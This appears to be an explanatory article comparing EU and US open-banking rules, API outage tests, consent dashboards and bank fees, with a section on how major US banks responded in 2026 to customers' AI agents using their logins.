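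The outage test shows why it was hard to write rules about quality. It works well when an API goes down completely, but it is slow to detect partial failures. If an API failed one request in five at random, any app that relied on it would be unpleasant to use, yet five failures in a row would occur only about once in 3,900 requests. If half of all requests failed, five in a row would occur about once in 62 requests. The original wording also covers only missing replies, so an API that quickly returned an error message might pass.

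### The rules that will replace PSD2

The EU has nearly finished two replacements for PSD2: a third directive, PSD3, on licensing, and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR) on how companies must behave. Under the PSR text, a request fails if the API returns an error message or doesn't respond. Banks must publish every quarter the share of requests that succeed, so a bank whose API failed one time in five would report 80%. The API must be at least as fast and as available as the bank's website for customers. Planned maintenance should normally take place between midnight and 6 a.m., with a month's notice.

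The EU's PSR text also states that screen scraping should "never be performed" and defines it as access without proper identification, so a company that identifies itself with a certificate when it reads the customer's website isn't screen scraping. Carpenter instead defines it by the use of a shared password.

Even so, the new rules on outages don't let companies fall back on the customer website. The bank has to repair the API quickly and tell the companies how long it will take. PennyPlan would lose its backup in exchange for a stronger guarantee that the API will work. That may be a poor trade if regulators enforce the new rules as slowly as the old ones, though the PSR gives them wider powers, including fines and periodic penalties.

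A regulator can let a bank offer its customer interface instead of an API if that interface has equivalent functions and uses common standards. It can also let a bank offer neither. These exemptions are meant for very small banks and banks whose customers have no use for open banking.

Customers get a consent dashboard, a page at their bank that lists the companies with access to their data, what kind of data each can access and for what purpose. They can withdraw access there, much as the lamp shop's customer could revoke ParcelHelper's grant. The bank must promptly notify the company when a customer withdraws consent, and the company must notify the bank of new consents. The dashboard has to warn that withdrawing access may have contractual consequences, but the bank may not use wording that discourages people from using other companies' services, some of which compete with its own.

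One-off payments won't appear on the dashboard. If a customer used an agent run by a licensed payment company to pay a single bill, she would have to look for the payment in her account history.

The rules aren't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted both texts on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The chair of the European Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting them unchanged. On 19 November, Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reported that the texts were still waiting for Parliament. The PSR will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)* (2026). If the EU publishes it in mid-January 2027, it will apply from early November 2028. Until then, PSD2 and the fallback remain in place.

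### In the United States, contracts came first

American banks and aggregators moved to APIs largely by agreement. FDX wrote a common standard based on OAuth tokens, scoped consent and registration of the companies that receive data. FDX (2026) counts more than 114 million customer accounts connected this way, though one person may have several. In March 2026, the bank Truist also agreed with Plaid to improve its API connections, according to *Plaid Deal Signals Banks’ Shift Toward API-First Open Banking* (2026) from the payments news site PYMNTS. PYMNTS had found that only about 11% of American consumers used open banking payments.

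The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, tried to make this practice mandatory. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts. In October 2024, the CFPB issued a rule that required banks to share account data through developer interfaces without charging fees. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule.

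The court found that the rule probably went beyond the CFPB's powers and was arbitrary, according to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026). The rule remains in the regulations but has no practical force. An appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rule, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

In August 2026, the CFPB sent its new proposal for White House review, which normally takes up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026). In November, National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reported that the CFPB had still not published a final rule. The main dispute is over fees, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on them. Berry's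 *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either the banks or the apps to sue, depending on the terms.

By November 2025, before the CFPB had finished rewriting its 2024 rule, JPMorgan Chase had reached agreements with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya under which they pay for access, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase reaches a paid deal with data aggregators* (2025). The bank lowered its initial demands, and the aggregators won concessions on how it would handle their requests. With the 2024 rule suspended, no federal rule in force prevents such fees, but the CFPB's rewrite could still change that.

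Banks argue that secure APIs are expensive to run and that large data transfers carry risks. Nowicki and Harper reply in *Trump Killed the CFPB's "Open Banking" Rule* that big banks gave apps this access free until recently and now want to weaken their competitors. They add that some of the largest data breaches happened at big banks. Their article is advocacy, but the dispute over motives closely resembles the one over Slack's limits on outside apps.

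Fees could fix the incentive problem that McInnes described, because a bank that earns money from its API has a reason to maintain it. But fees could also price out small apps, and a bank could set its fees high enough to protect its own products. The EU made access to basic data free but lets banks charge for extras, such as recurring payments whose amounts vary. That seems a sensible compromise, although it gives banks little reason to improve the free access.

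### AI agents at the bank's login page

In October 2026, AI agents revived the argument over screens and APIs. Meta had released an assistant called Muse, and customers could give such agents their bank logins. FDX had asked the industry in April how its standard should handle agents, and it reported receiving 30 submissions (FDX, 2026).

| Bank | What it did in October 2026 | What customers can still use |
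|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Said outside agents may not log in and act for customers | Read-only data through companies such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Said it blocks unauthorised agents trying to move money, 10 to 20 times a week | Its own assistant; it is developing controlled connections for outside agents |
| Citigroup | Said outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data |
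| Wells Fargo | Wrote new terms, effective 24 November | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks services that use shared logins when it can. JPMorgan's consumer bank, Chase, also requires agents to identify themselves and mark their traffic as automated.

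Banks have good security reasons for keeping agents out, including prompt injection and the lack of a separate audit trail, but they also benefit financially. According to National Law Review, checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with $330 to $500. An agent could automatically move money to the alternatives, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year.

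*JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that JPMorgan is testing its own tool that moves customers' money to earn more. That makes it harder to believe that the bank blocks outside agents only for security.

In September, Chase also began introducing its own consent dashboard, where customers can see connected apps, shorten their access or unlink them. Chase designed the dashboard for apps that connect through its approved channels, so a customer who wants to stop an agent that uses her password won't find the agent there unless she has also connected it through one of those channels.

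An American customer whose agent reads balances through Plaid therefore has a safe way to let it read her account, but no safe way to let it pay. To pay a bill through JPMorgan, the agent has to use her login, which the bank forbids. In the EU, a licensed company can start payments through the bank's API, so an operator with a payment licence could build an agent that pays bills without the customer's password.

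### What the open web lacks

The EU's arrangement depends on conditions that the lamp shop and CloudHelper don't have.

PennyPlan needs authorisation to use a bank's API, and if it breaks the rules, it can't simply return under a new name. CloudHelper needs only a domain and a key. Companies like OpenAI could get a licence, but requiring one from every operator would be a heavy burden for small start-ups and would make little sense for someone running OpenClaw on her own laptop.

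If a bank blocks a payment company's access, the company can complain to a national authority, which can order the bank to stop. The operator of an AI agent blocked by an online shop usually has no such regulator and can complain only to the shop. Competition law might help against a very large platform, but nobody regularly checks whether an online shop's API works as well as its website.

JPMorgan could cover much of its traffic by signing agreements with four aggregators. If 1,000 banks and 1,000 apps all wanted to connect, a separate contract for every pair would mean a million contracts. They would need only 8,000 if each bank and app signed with the same four aggregators. There are far more websites and agents than there are banks and apps in this example, and most shops have never negotiated with an agent operator. Cloudflare's list of verified bots does part of an aggregator's job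 by helping sites decide which bots to admit, but it doesn't give agents a common way to cancel an order.

The EU told companies not to pose as customers, but it also required banks to give them access. A shop can block agents from its screens without offering an API, which would shut out customers who depend on an agent. A general duty to provide access would be expensive, though. The EU excuses some very small banks from building an API, and many shops are even smaller.

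Banks also offer much the same things, mainly balances, transaction lists and payments, so one standard can describe most of what an app needs. Restaurants, airlines and lamp shops differ far more from one another, so a common interface for them would be harder to write and maintain.

Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to a company that a personal agent is acting for a customer. Like Web Bot Auth, it could supply the identification part of the EU's system. A bank would still be free to block an agent that used Poppy, and the agent's operator would have no regulator to appeal to.
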